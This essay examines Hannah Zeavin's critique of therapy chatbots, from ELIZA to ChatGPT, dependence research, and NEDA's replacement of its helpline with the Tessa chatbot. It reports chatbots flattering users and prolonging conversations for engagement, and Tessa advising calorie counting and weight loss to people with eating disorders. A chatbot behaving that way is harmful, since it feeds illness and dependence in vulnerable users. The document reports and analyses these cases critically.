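# Hannah Zeavin on chatbots used as therapists

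## From ELIZA to ChatGPT: the history behind Zeavin's argument

Hannah Zeavin is a historian of science and media who studies therapy conducted at a distance, by letter, telephone, radio or software. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many people have turned to chatbots for comfort, advice or something close to treatment, and Zeavin has criticised services that replace human helpers with such programs. Her criticism draws on a history that begins with ELIZA, a program written between 1964 and 1966 by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and with a quarrel among his colleagues over whether a computer should ever treat a patient.

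Zeavin is an associate professor in the history department and the Berkeley Center for New Media at the University of California, Berkeley, according to The Yale Review's contributor page *Hannah Zeavin*. Zeavin received a doctorate in media, culture and communication from New York University in 2018 and then published two books with MIT Press, *The Distance Cure* (2021) and *Mother Media* (2025), a study of technology and parenting. Zeavin is also the founding editor of *Parapraxis*, a magazine for psychoanalysis. *The Distance Cure* grew partly out of Zeavin's experience with a crisis hotline in the San Francisco Bay Area. Zeavin trained for the hotline and had volunteered there on and off for about six years by 2021, when the webzine Mad in America published an interview about the work.

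### Three parties to a therapy

Zeavin argues in *The Distance Cure* that therapy, which therapists have long described as a conversation between two people in a room, has always had three parties: the therapist, the patient and the technology they communicate through. That technology may be a letter or a telephone line, but her claim also covers the consulting room, because even two people sitting together communicate only through some medium. In *The Long, Tangled History of Teletherapy*, a June 2022 review in The Nation, Danielle Carr rightly called this idea of media "vertiginously broad".

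Zeavin's first evidence comes from Freud, who from 1897 conducted his self-analysis in letters to a colleague, Wilhelm Fliess. Zeavin treats the letters as the means of the analysis, whereas most scholars had read them as a record of it. Freud later treated a five-year-old boy, known as Little Hans, whom he met only once. The boy's father sent Freud written reports and acted on his advice. If the founder of psychoanalysis worked by post, distance can hardly be a later corruption of the method. Carr accepts this but finds Little Hans an awkward example, because a 1963 paper showed from the father's transcripts that he had been telling the boy what to say. Some channels seem to work worse than others, and Carr points out that once physical presence is no longer the standard, somebody has to propose another.

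Zeavin cannot object to chatbots because they work through a screen, since letters and hotlines also worked at a distance. "Distance is not the opposite of presence; absence is," Zeavin told Mad in America. The remaining objection is that a chatbot leaves the patient with the technology and no therapist. Zeavin calls this kind of care, in which a person uses a device to look after themselves, auto-intimacy. The distinction between therapist and technology is not always clear, though. A summary of Zeavin's book lists chatbots among the possible therapists, which would make one machine both.

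### How ELIZA produced a reply

Weizenbaum wanted a conversation in which one side didn't need to know anything. He chose a psychiatrist, and joked in 1984 that he might have come up with a bartender if he had thought for ten more minutes, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World’s First Chatbot Dedicated His Life*. ELIZA's best-known script imitated Rogerian therapy, in which the patient leads and the therapist often repeats the patient's own words.

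ELIZA searched each typed sentence for keywords on a list. Each keyword had rules for splitting the sentence at a given pattern and putting one of the pieces into a ready-made reply, with the pronouns switched. So ELIZA could answer "I am" followed by any phrase with "How long have you been" followed by the same phrase, whatever it meant. When it found no keyword, it printed a stock phrase such as "please go on".

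*TALKING TO OURSELVES* (Khullar, 2023) reprints an exchange with ELIZA. The user types, "My boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA finds the keyword "my", changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", and prints the sentence back. The user adds that the boyfriend says "I'm depressed much of the time". A rule looks for "I am" followed by a word from a short list of unhappy states, so ELIZA keeps "depressed", discards the rest and prints that it is sorry to hear the user is depressed. The user's next line, "I am unhappy", fits the same rule. Weizenbaum's script held several replies for each rule and ELIZA used them in turn, so this time it asks whether coming here will help the user "not to be unhappy". The exchange reads well, but a trainee therapist might have caught a slip in the reply about depression. It was the boyfriend who said that the user was depressed, and the rule discarded "he says"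 and returned his opinion as a fact.

ELIZA's replies stop making sense sooner in longer sessions. When the hosts of WBUR's *Good Bot, Bad Bot* (2022) tried a web version, they addressed the program by name and typed that it was making them depressed. It replied, "What makes you think I'm making you depressed, Eliza?" because the template had copied the program's own name into the question.

Developers train a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, on what the American Psychoanalytic Association's *Questioning Artificial Intelligence in Psychoanalysis* describes as massive corpora of human speech and writing. The model uses the conversation so far to compute how probable each possible next word or piece of a word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. It has no list of keywords and prewritten replies like ELIZA's,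 and everything the user has typed in the conversation can affect what it writes.

Companies have kept selling scripted chatbots since LLMs arrived. Like ELIZA, these choose among replies or rules written in advance. One example is Wysa, a mental health app that health services in England use. Its UK managing director told Kleeman (2023), in *Does AI know you better than you know yourself?*, that its clinical conversations were "pre-scripted, auditable and trackable". Kleeman soon tired of the app's stock phrases.

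### The quarrel over computer therapy

People confided in ELIZA despite its limits. When Weizenbaum's secretary first tried the program, she asked him to leave the room so she could continue in private. Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that a brief encounter with a fairly simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The habit of reading human qualities into a machine is now called the "ELIZA effect".

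Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist whom Weizenbaum had befriended at Stanford, drew the opposite lesson. Colby had worked at a large state mental hospital where, according to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*, patients were lucky to see a therapist once a month. A program that could handle even part of a therapeutic conversation might reach people no therapist had time for, at low cost, and they might speak to it more freely. The astronomer Carl Sagan took up the idea in 1975, imagining rows of computer terminals, like telephone booths, where a session would cost a few dollars.

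Weizenbaum later said that he broke with the field over the claim that ELIZA had therapeutic value. He called computerised psychiatry "an obscene idea". In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he wrote that "there are certain tasks which computers ought not be made to do", whether or not computers could do them. John McCarthy, who had co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, thought the book "moralistic and incoherent". He answered that computer psychotherapy of the kind Colby proposed "would be moral if it would cure people".

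McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed about whether the ethics of computer therapy depended on its results. McCarthy wanted to try the treatment and see who recovered before judging it. Weizenbaum had already declared the results irrelevant. No trial could refute his position, but he still owed an explanation to the patient in a hospital like Colby's who would otherwise see no one for a month. Colby's argument is also incomplete, because a shortage of therapists is a reason to do something but doesn't show that a program will help.

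Colby's own programs did little to fill that gap. He built SHRINK at Stanford to process patients quickly as they entered hospital. The Nation quotes his puzzled report that almost everyone who used it came to feel "annoyed and frustrated", and one user complained that the program was just a machine and could not experience what a person experiences. In 1991 Colby released *Overcoming Depression*, software for home computers that promised to make patients experts in their own condition. The National Institute of Mental Health stopped funding it after a few years. Colby predicted that private companies would pay for such work once they saw how much money there was in it, and in 2020 mental health start-ups of all kinds raised $1.5 billion.

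McCarthy's condition has since had a partial test with a far better program. Therabot, built by researchers at Dartmouth, was the first mental health chatbot based on generative AI to show clinical results in a published trial, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). Its users were adults with clinically significant depression or anxiety, or at raised risk of an eating disorder. Xi (2026) reports in *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* that their symptoms fell further than those of a waitlist control group, who received no treatment until the study ended. That is the right comparison for Colby's hospital, where the alternative was close to nothing. It does not show how the program would fare against a therapist, and fewer symptoms are not quite the cure that McCarthy had in mind.

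### What Zeavin takes from the quarrel

Zeavin wrote that "AI for care is as old as AI itself" in *Care as a Tool, Care as a Weapon*, a 2021 essay for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. The essay predates ChatGPT, and its examples are ELIZA, hospital algorithms, therapy apps and robots that look after the elderly. Her claim is slightly exaggerated if taken literally, since the term "artificial intelligence" dates from a 1956 workshop, eight years before Weizenbaum started on ELIZA. But she is right that, since ELIZA, people have proposed automated care either as an alternative to human care or as a stopgap where human care is out of reach.

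Zeavin takes Colby's problem seriously but distrusts his solution. Zeavin argues that automated care often excludes or harms the people it promises to reach, and its makers generally don't have to meet the research standards of medicine. Weizenbaum tended to present the human therapist as a pure alternative, but Zeavin does not. Human care also discriminates, and Zeavin objects that software repeats this discrimination on a larger scale.

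The essay still comes close to Weizenbaum's position in one place, where Zeavin writes that an algorithm "will not (and cannot) be there as true aid" when people need care most. There is evidence for "will not", mostly about how hospitals, companies and states use these systems, but those uses could in principle change. "Cannot" is a much larger claim. It assumes that care is always a relation between one being and another, which Zeavin asserts more than argues, and a reader who sides with McCarthy has no particular reason to accept it.

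Interviews or essays from 2023 to 2026 in which Zeavin compares ChatGPT with ELIZA by name are hard to find, and may not exist. *Beware The Robo-Therapist* (Bender and Hanna, 2023), a podcast recorded with Zeavin on 8 June 2023, comes closest. In it, Zeavin described the hotline volunteer and the bot as two mid-century ideas about how to "batch process patients", both cheap or free, and asked what the real cost was. The bot was probably ELIZA or one of its imitators. If so, the emphasis had moved from Weizenbaum's worry about the illusion in the user's mind to the question of who saves money when a program answers.

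Other writers have made the connection to current chatbots more directly. Data & Society's *All the Lonely People* applies the term auto-intimacy to people who value a chatbot as a journal that replies.

### How much of the comparison survives

The ELIZA effect probably applies to newer chatbots too. If a few rules about pronouns were enough to produce it in 1966, fluent and relevant replies should attract at least as much trust. But the effect was never automatic, as SHRINK's furious users showed, and "delusional" may be the wrong word for it. Woebot, a chatbot that leads users through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, is openly presented as a cartoon robot. People formed emotional connections with it anyway, and it drew 50,000 users in its first five days. 99% Invisible suggests that people who talk to chatbots are partly playing. Someone can rely on a program while knowing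 exactly what it is, in which case a label that says "I am a bot" would help less than Weizenbaum's diagnosis implies.

Zeavin's history very closely matches how institutions behave today. Kleeman cites 2022 figures showing that 23 per cent of National Health Service (NHS) patients waited more than 12 weeks to begin mental health treatment. Wysa won contracts with 17 NHS services in England within 18 months. Another company, Cass, advertised its chatbot by saying that in anxious times "any help is a good thing", which is Colby's argument without the hospital setting. A health service with long queues has the same motive to buy a chatbot whether the program matches keywords or predicts words.

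Weizenbaum's moral objection also still applies, because he never based it on ELIZA's limitations. He called the program "a party trick" in an interview that the Los Angeles Times (2023) later recounted, and he expected far more sophisticated successors. He argued that whatever a computer might come to experience, it would not know loneliness as people do.

The comparison fails on quality. Herbert Lin, a Stanford scholar who names Weizenbaum as a key influence, told Smithsonian magazine that today's programs resemble ELIZA about as closely as a 747 resembles the Wright brothers' plane. ELIZA's shortcomings therefore can't be used to show what an LLM lacks. An LLM has no counterpart to the rule that lost "he says", and it can easily ask whether the user agrees with the boyfriend. *When ELIZA meets therapists* compared ChatGPT's answers to written vignettes about couple therapy with those of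 therapists. The study cites earlier findings that therapists rate AI-written replies highly and that such replies can outperform those of professionals. ELIZA could not have competed with therapists on this task, although answering a vignette well falls short of providing a course of treatment.

Greater capability also brings failures that ELIZA could not have had. An LLM can give advice that nobody put into a script or rules, which a scripted chatbot, however inept, cannot do. Zeavin noted this difference in 2023, telling Bender and Hanna that LLMs often have a "bad free associative logic" in which talk of bodies leads to weight and then to weight loss. That is a loose description of how the models work, but the danger it describes has no precedent in the 1960s.

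In the 1960s and 1970s many people expected computers to replace therapists. Zeavin's last chapter describes how the 1990s instead brought message boards, email and chat that connected people with other people. In The Nation in June 2022, Carr drew a parallel with more recent predictions about AI, which had also proved wrong. That parallel has aged badly. ChatGPT appeared five months later, and by 2025, according to a study cited by Smithsonian magazine, 72 per cent of teenagers had tried an AI companion and more than half used one regularly. SHRINK failed in large part because people could not stand talking to it, an obstacle that chatbots no longer face.

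## Caring for oneself through a machine, and the risk of dependence

SHRINK's users were eager to stop using it. Zeavin's account of automated care describes the opposite problem, in which people return to a program every day and come to need it. She presented this account in her 2021 essay on care, under the name auto-intimacy.

### How auto-intimacy works

Zeavin's argument has five steps, although she does not number them. The first is that apps shift responsibility for care onto the patient. In treatment, a patient works with a practitioner, and a health system is responsible for the result. With an app, the patient is expected to do the work alone, such as keeping a gratitude list, meeting a daily step count or taking a course of cognitive behavioural therapy. This isn't always the patient's idea, since some employers offer such apps in wellness plans and some insurers reward people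 for using them.

Since nobody else is giving the care, patients need a reason to keep going, and app makers often present the work as a game. The rewards then ensure what Zeavin calls "the return again and again to the screen". In the fourth step, users end up looking after the app they bought to care for them. They have to give it attention, pay for it and update it, and every session adds to the data its owner can mine. Finally, the market that produced the app can remove it. Zeavin writes that such apps "just as easily disappear", and their users lose something they had come to rely on.

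Zeavin objects to companies turning self-care into a service on demand, not to self-care itself. She cites the poet Audre Lorde, who wrote of it as a political act. Her essay is short and offers no evidence about users. She assumes that games produce compliance, but plenty of people abandon self-help apps. Kleeman, who lost patience with Wysa, is probably a more typical customer than the one in Zeavin's third step.

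### From apps to ChatGPT

Zeavin was describing apps that set exercises and follow scripts. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is the closest look at how far her steps fit LLMs. It followed 18 adults in the United States over six months. All 18 gave interviews, and groups of seven or eight also kept diaries for four weeks, joined focus groups or returned for a final interview. Everyone already used an LLM at least weekly for emotional support, so the study can't show how common any of this is.

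The first step needs changing, because most of these people started with work, school assignments or planning and drifted into personal matters without an employer or insurer sending them there. One could not remember how it began, and noticed only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?" Nobody had formally made these people responsible for managing their own care, but many ended up doing so, often because they had lost a therapist or never found one.

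The second step is mostly missing from ChatGPT, which awards no points for a gratitude list. The third step works without points, because the conversation itself brings people back. Participants complained that their chatbots agreed with everything, which they called "glazing", and ended each reply with more questions. One participant told the chatbot to stop and got another message promising not to bother them. Vecchione and colleagues attribute these behaviors to companies' interest in engagement, though they allow that some of the flattery may be an unintended result of training. This matters to Zeavin's account because a company can correct an accident of training more readily than it can give up a source of revenue. OpenAI withdrew an update in April 2025 after users found it too flattering.

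The fourth step applies almost unchanged. Companion chatbots, which people use as a friend, partner or confidant, charge directly for closeness. Scientific American reports that some apps charge $10 to $20 a month for extra options, and that Replika charges for statuses such as partner or spouse. Users of general-purpose LLMs also do unpaid maintenance. Many of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had written standing instructions against flattery, and one compared the constant correcting to "pulling the leash on it". A therapist would normally do that work by noticing when agreement has stopped helping, but with an LLM the patient has to do it, and may be in no state to.

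Zeavin wrote about services that close, but the fifth step can now happen while a service stays open. One participant had spent months building a romantic partner on ChatGPT. He knew throughout that he was talking to a program, but said his heart rate still went up. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model behind the persona, he felt that the company had "lobotomized" her, because she now refused subjects they used to discuss. He tried to rebuild her on another platform and got "a xerox of a Xerox". The refusals look like safety measures, and the case is awkward for anyone who wants companies to curb dependence because they hurt a person who was already dependent.

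People can lose human care too. Michigan Public's *With therapy hard to get, people lean on AI for mental health* (2025) describes Kristen Johansson, who had seen the same therapist for five years when the therapist stopped taking insurance and the price of a session rose from $30 to $275. Six months later, Johansson was talking to ChatGPT every day. Zeavin's fifth step is therefore a better criticism of care that depends on a market than of software.

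### "Her" and "it"

Johansson calls ChatGPT "she". Zeavin had remarked on a similar habit among the makers of therapy chatbots in June 2023, when Bender and Hanna were discussing Tessa, a US eating disorder charity's chatbot. One of its creators had told a reporter that the team "wrote her to attempt to be empathetic", then conceded that "it is not, again, a human". Emily Bender, a linguist, pointed out that the creator said "her" when describing Tessa's empathy and "it" when playing the program down.

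Zeavin answered that almost every bot in the field "is always feminized", and took the slip as a sign that the makers want users to think of the program as a person but can't fully do so themselves. "Almost every" is too strong, since Woebot and Therabot are plainly names for machines. But Zeavin had made a related point in the 2021 essay, which counts feminised care robots among the ways automation carries old ideas about gender into new equipment.

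ChatGPT has no woman's name, and its users choose the pronoun themselves. Several participants in the study by Vecchione and colleagues gave their chatbots names and genders, then felt they had to explain that they knew the chatbots were artificial. Bender noticed this hesitation in a creator's sentence, and it now appears among users, who have less to gain from it.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

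Zeavin seems to have said little in public about dependence on chatbots since ChatGPT appeared. In the 2023 podcast with Bender and Hanna, her phrase "so many who have come to rely on this form" referred to crisis lines, where people answer, and her complaint was about the use of callers' data. In March 2025, *Talking to AI 'Is Not Therapy,' Mental Health Scholar Warns* (Ticong, 2025) quoted another remark of hers from The Washington Post. Zeavin granted that people can feel better after writing in a diary, talking aloud to themselves or texting with a machine, and added, "That is not therapy." Neither remark mentions loneliness or companion chatbots. The Data & Society researchers who applied auto-intimacy to LLMs were extending her idea. Evidence about ChatGPT is relevant to her 2021 account, but it does not test anything she has said about ChatGPT and dependence.

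The largest such study in 2025 was a randomised trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. Some typed, while others spoke to a version with either a neutral or a more engaging voice. The researchers also assigned each participant to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* (2025) reports that the heaviest users were lonelier, socialised less with other people and showed more signs of emotional dependence. The top tenth by time spent were more than twice as likely as the bottom tenth to seek emotional support from ChatGPT, and almost three times as likely to feel distress if they couldn't use it.

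That resembles Zeavin's picture of people returning to the screen, but it is only a correlation. The researchers assigned the medium and the topic, but participants decided how far to go beyond five minutes, so lonely people may have talked more. Cathy Fang, the study's lead author at MIT, told AI Frontiers that the direction of cause was still open and that future studies could add a comparison group without AI. Because this trial had no such group, it can't show whether a month with ChatGPT left anyone lonelier than a month without it would have.

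The results for voice are harder to explain by the seductiveness of the machine. At low and moderate levels of use, people who spoke to ChatGPT reported less loneliness and dependence than people who typed. This advantage shrank among heavy users, and it shrank more with the neutral voice than with the engaging one. Random assignment supports the comparison of voice with text, but not the comparison of light with heavy users, because participants again chose how much to use the chatbot.

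Most users felt neutral towards ChatGPT, according to Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis*. In the article, Sandhini Agarwal, an OpenAI researcher, described ChatGPT as "very much geared as a knowledge worker" and thought effects on well-being would become really important as companies designed more personal companions.

### Support as a by-product

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, doubt that work tools and companions are clearly distinct. Someone asks for help with a tense email, grumbles about the colleague who will receive it and gets a kind reply. This goes better than they expected, so next time they may bring the grievance without the email. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, a term from research on decisions for the way earlier choices shape later ones. The paper's title makes it easy to confuse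 this with being dependent on something. Zeavin came close to the first half of their idea in 2021, when she wrote that marketing care through a personal device can make it "indistinct from just another moment of habitual media use".

For the second half, Shi and colleagues further analyze data from the 981-person trial that Fang led, rather than running a second study. At the start and end of the month, participants said whether they would rather confide in another person or an AI.

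| Assigned conversations | Preference for a human | Preference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | down 10.3% | up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | down 5.4% | up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | little change | little change |

This is better evidence of cause than the findings on heavy use, because the researchers chose the topics at random and the non-personal group serves as a rough control. But it is still evidence about what people say they prefer, which Shi and colleagues admit may not match what they do. After discussing private matters with ChatGPT for a month at a researcher's request, a person may have learned only that it is better at this than they thought.

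The table also undercuts half of the paper's argument, because the non-personal group, which came closest to ordinary task use, barely changed its preferences. Personal conversation changed what people wanted, but the trial doesn't show that tasks turn into personal conversation. Shi and colleagues base that claim on an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not been looking for one. The 18 participants in the interview study mostly describe the same experience. But both samples consist of people who made that shift, and leave out those who used a chatbot only for tasks.

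Wider figures suggest the second group is much larger. Shi and colleagues put emotional support at about 3 per cent of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude, although around a quarter of US users say they have turned to AI for it. Attachment is even less common. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026) reports that fewer than 10 per cent of 25- to 34-year-olds, the most attached group, felt an emotional bond with an AI system.

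### Journals and supplements

Many people who confide in chatbots already have a therapist, or never thought of the chatbot as one. *What Happens When People Turn to Chatbots for Therapy?* (Vecchione, 2025) reports on early interviews for the Data & Society project. Some users added a chatbot to therapy, some used it instead, and others regarded it as a kind of journal. One said that using it was like "shining a flashlight" on their emotions, whereas therapy turned on all the lights. Ocean State Media's *Many people now trust AI with their feelings* describes a patient who talks to Claude between sessions and uses it to prepare for the next one, and a Boston psychiatrist, Christine Crawford, who uses AI to work through the emotions her job brings up.

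WBUR's *Our mental health in the hands of AI* (2025) features Abhigna Yerabati, a 25-year-old in Indiana who spent 540 hours with ChatGPT, recorded daily "wins" there and credits it with her recovery. Her record of wins resembles the gratitude list in Zeavin's first step. One person's recovery can't establish what caused it, but Zeavin's essay doesn't establish that such exercises fail.

These accounts are evidence against the strongest version of Zeavin's view, in which care without another person hardly counts as care. They are consistent with the remark Ticong quoted, in which she accepts that a diary or a machine can make people feel better but objects to calling it therapy. Users who call their chatbot a journal agree with her on that point.

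Using a chatbot alongside professional care is also less common than the reply suggests. Nearly 60 per cent of adults who had used a chatbot for their mental health did not follow up with a professional, according to a poll reported in KFF Health News' *Your New Therapist*. Some of them presumably didn't need to. Vecchione and colleagues found that most of their participants used the chatbot to fill gaps between other kinds of support, not to replace them, but that support included friends and family, who may not know about the chatbot. The man with the romantic persona had stopped seeing a therapist, partly because of the cost. When he cut down on chatbot sessions that ran for hours, he noticed "a little bit of withdrawal".

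A chatbot also differs from a journal because it replies. It can take the user's side in an argument or keep asking questions late at night. One participant told Vecchione and colleagues that the chatbot's questions "really made me spiral worse", and that a conversation with a human therapist later settled the matter. Another thought she had spent time dissecting situations she would otherwise have got over much sooner. The researchers at Data & Society, who are more sympathetic to users than Zeavin is, worry that such a conversation can end up repeating the user's own scripts.

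A therapist or an attentive friend can interrupt that echo. On this point the reply does answer Zeavin, because relying on a chatbot is less dangerous when somebody else can notice it. The participant who spiralled had a therapist to go to. But the reply is much weaker for people who use a chatbot because they have nobody else, and Zeavin was most concerned about them in 2021.

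## Replacing helpline workers with a chatbot

The first crisis lines were also meant for people who had nobody else. Zeavin told Mangan the history of these lines in 2022 in *Precisely No*, a podcast episode about police and mental health. It begins in London in the early 1950s with Chad Varah, a vicar whose first church duty had been to bury a 13-year-old girl who had killed herself. Suicidal people could call the police, although attempting suicide was a crime, or see a psychiatrist, but none of the parishioners Varah referred to one ever went. Varah and a colleague, Viviana Prosser, set up a telephone line in a bombed church and soon trained ordinary volunteers to answer it. The volunteers, who became known as the Samaritans, offered callers a sympathetic conversation without judgment.

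Bernard Mayes, a British priest who hid his homosexuality, adapted the idea in San Francisco. He kept the telephone and the volunteers but would not refer callers to psychiatrists, who then classed homosexuality as a disorder and could hold patients against their will. According to Zeavin, the professionals at the Los Angeles Suicide Prevention Center tried to shut his line down because peers, not experts, answered it, and they copied it when that failed.

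Zeavin values the crisis line because it was free and anonymous, and offered an alternative to both the police and psychiatry. She acknowledges that not every line stayed that way. Her 2023 article on a film about an early hotline, *Beyond Diagnosis*, places the hotline ambiguously between peer care and state intervention, and some lines today send police to callers.

Zeavin groups hotline volunteers with chatbots because both are cheap substitutes for a therapist, who sees one patient at a time and has to be paid. A helpline that swaps its volunteers for a chatbot is therefore replacing one cheap substitute with another, and Zeavin can't object that the chatbot lacks a professional's qualifications, since the volunteers lack them too.

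Zeavin can object that a chatbot lacks a volunteer's training and experience. She told Bender and Hanna that she trained in person for four months, including for calls from suicidal people, before she could take a call on a rape crisis line. Volunteers may also know the problem from their own lives, as many did at the helpline that prompted the podcast.

### The closing of the NEDA helpline

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, had run a helpline for more than 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. Contacts more than doubled after the pandemic began, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, and more of them came from people who were suicidal or facing abuse. The five or six paid staff, two supervisors and 90 to 165 volunteers could not respond immediately to 46 per cent of first contacts,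 and a reply to a message could take 6 to 11 days.

Staff and managers agreed that this was unsustainable. The staff wanted better conditions and more colleagues. In *Chatbots Can't Care Like We Do*, Harper (2023) describes how she and other helpline workers petitioned for a safer workplace in September 2022 and then formed a union. Their union vote became official on 27 March 2023. Four days later, NEDA's board chair told them on a call that NEDA would wind down the helpline and expected to move to its chatbot, Tessa, around 1 June.

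NEDA denied that the union had anything to do with the decision. Managers said the charity now had a legal duty to report abuse and suicide risk, which raised its insurance premiums, and that its volunteers had no crisis training. "We are not a crisis line," they wrote to volunteers. Zeavin accepted on the podcast that hotlines face more legal pressure than they did in the 1950s. But she said volunteers are often very well prepared, though she did not know how NEDA trained its own.

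Four days is a suspiciously short interval, and Hanna called the decision clear retaliation. But Fortune (2023) was wrong to report that NEDA introduced Tessa after the staff decided to unionise. NEDA had funded the chatbot's development since 2018, and Futurism reports that it appeared on the charity's website in February 2022, seven months before the petition. NEDA therefore did not build Tessa to break a union, but it may have become more willing to rely on the chatbot once staff had unionised, though the overload and the insurance bill also gave it reasons to do so.

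NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, later said that people had conflated separate decisions about the helpline and about Tessa. That is hard to reconcile with the promise of a "pivot" to "a moderated, fully automated resource, Tessa" in the email to volunteers on 31 March.

### Tessa's advice

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, led the team that designed Tessa, a scripted chatbot that took users through several weeks of exercises on body image. They wrote it for the roughly 80 per cent of people with eating disorders who never receive formal treatment. In a small study, college students who used it were less worried about their weight and shape after three and six months than a control group was. The team had not meant Tessa to answer a helpline, and Fitzsimmons-Craft told WHYY that it was not "a listening ear, maybe like the helpline was".

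Sharon Maxwell, a consultant in San Diego who had recovered from an eating disorder, tried Tessa in late May. She asked how it supported people with eating disorders, and its answer included "healthy eating habits". When she asked for details, it advised her to lose one to two pounds a week by counting calories. According to Kleeman, it also suggested weekly weighing and using callipers to measure body fat. Maxwell pointed out that much of this would sound harmless to most people, but that a focus on weight loss feeds the illness in someone with an eating disorder. The psychologist Alexis Conason also tried Tessa and got similar replies.

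NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May, less than a day after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots. The helpline closed at about the same time (in May according to WHYY, on 1 June according to Harper's union), so people who had depended on it lost both services.

Zeavin, Bender and Hanna did not know on 8 June whether Tessa contained an LLM, though Bender had seen an unconfirmed report of an upgrade. That same day, Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reported confirmation from Michiel Rauws, the head of Cass, the company that operated Tessa. He said that a "systems upgrade" in 2022 had added a question-and-answer feature that used generative AI to write new replies. Thompson said that nobody had told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would have refused it. Rauws said that the contract covered it. Neither disputes that the change happened, so Harper's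 statement of 2 June that Tessa "simply parses stock language" was out of date.

So Zeavin guessed correctly when she blamed an LLM's "bad free associative logic". Healthy eating and dieting often appear together in ordinary writing, so a model that computes likely continuations will tend to move from one to the other unless its developers prevent it. Maxwell's conversation went almost exactly that way. Rauws didn't say which model Cass had used, but Tessa's designers had scripted nothing like those replies, so an LLM is by far the most likely source.

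Her explanation doesn't cover Tessa's earlier failures. In one study of the scripted version, Tessa asked a user for a small healthy eating goal, the user typed "Don't eat", and the program congratulated them on their hard work. It printed the same praise whatever the answer was, so it wasn't making any association. In October 2022 Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder charity, complained that Tessa had told her to replace crisps with a healthier snack. Rauws attributed that to prewritten text, although Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it.

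Free association also can't explain how a company changed a program for vulnerable people without the charity's knowledge, as NEDA says it did. Thompson said that NEDA would never have approved the upgrade, but NEDA had already received Ostroff's complaint when it chose Tessa to replace the helpline. Better scripts or a better model might have prevented the diet advice, but they wouldn't have turned a course on body image into a service for the people who had been calling the helpline.

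### Who gets a person and who gets a program

Zeavin's larger complaint is that automating hotlines puts the risk on the people with the fewest alternatives, while those who can pay go on seeing a therapist. She told Bender and Hanna that the people in distress who turn to hotlines mostly can't afford "one-to-one therapy in a shrink's office". She made the same argument about a chatbot that JPMorgan was planning for investment advice, which she expected to serve people with little to invest and so widen inequality. Şerife Tekin, a philosopher of psychiatry whom Kleeman interviewed, similarly fears a two-tier system in which the poor get the cheaper option.

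The best reply is that many of these people would otherwise get no help, so for them the chatbot isn't taking the place of a therapist. The Centre for Mental Health's *Unequal benefits, unequal harms* (2026) reports that only around half of people in England with common mental health problems receive treatment, mostly medication. In the United States, 137 million people live in areas with an official shortage of mental health professionals, according to Psychiatric Times (2026).

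Zeavin's history supports this reply. The Los Angeles professionals objected to Mayes's volunteers much as critics now object to chatbots, as an unqualified substitute for proper care. In her account, they were wrong, and the cheap substitute reached people whom psychiatrists had frightened away. Someone who defends the volunteers of the 1950s can't reject a new form of care just because it is cheap and experts disapprove.

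But the reply depends on the chatbot adding to the care available, and at NEDA it replaced care that people were already getting. One volunteer, Nicole Rivers, had helped an 11-year-old girl in Greece who was afraid to tell her parents about her eating disorder. Rivers reassured her that it wasn't her fault and suggested ways to explain the illness to them. Long waits for that kind of conversation are a good argument for more volunteers, or for a chatbot that answers while people wait. Another volunteer, Faith Fischetti, proposed the second option, in which a chatbot would screen people around the clock and people would still staff the helpline.

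Inequality can also grow where no service closes. David Gilbert, the patient advocate who wrote the Centre for Mental Health paper, has asked AI for help with his own mental health. He still finds that these chatbots have spread faster than protections against harm, and that their spread can make inequality worse. If a chatbot does little good, offering it to people without a therapist leaves the gap in care unchanged and makes it easier to ignore.

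### Better than waiting?

The Dartmouth trial of Therabot, which Michael Heinz and colleagues published in March 2025, is the best-known evidence that an LLM can do some good. According to The Mental Elf, the researchers randomly assigned 210 adults, 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waitlist. For four weeks the Therabot group received daily prompts to use the chatbot, and for the next four they could use it without prompts.

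Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51 per cent for depression, 31 per cent for anxiety and 19 per cent for concerns about body image and weight. The last result matters after Tessa because it suggests that a generative chatbot can help people at risk of an eating disorder. Nearly three-quarters of the Therabot group had no other treatment, according to The Brighter Side's *World’s first therapy chatbot proves AI can provide ‘gold-standard’ care*, so most were in the position the access argument describes.

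Dartmouth reports that the study team was ready to step in if a participant expressed suicidal thoughts or Therabot replied badly. Heinz and colleagues did not test what a helpline would offer if it dismissed its staff and installed the same software.

People often join a trial when they feel at their worst, and many would improve over a month anyway. Researchers use a waitlist group to estimate that improvement, so they can credit the remaining difference to the offer of treatment. But that offer included daily reminders, attention from a research team and the expectation of getting better, as well as the conversation with Therabot. People on a waitlist also know they are getting nothing, which may discourage them or lead them to put off seeking help elsewhere. Both effects can make a treatment look better than it is.

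Comparing a chatbot with a waitlist may make sense for a hospital like Colby's, but it was the wrong comparison for NEDA. When Hanna mentioned on the podcast that Tessa's designers had compared it with a waitlist, Bender replied that NEDA's choice was between a chatbot and volunteers.

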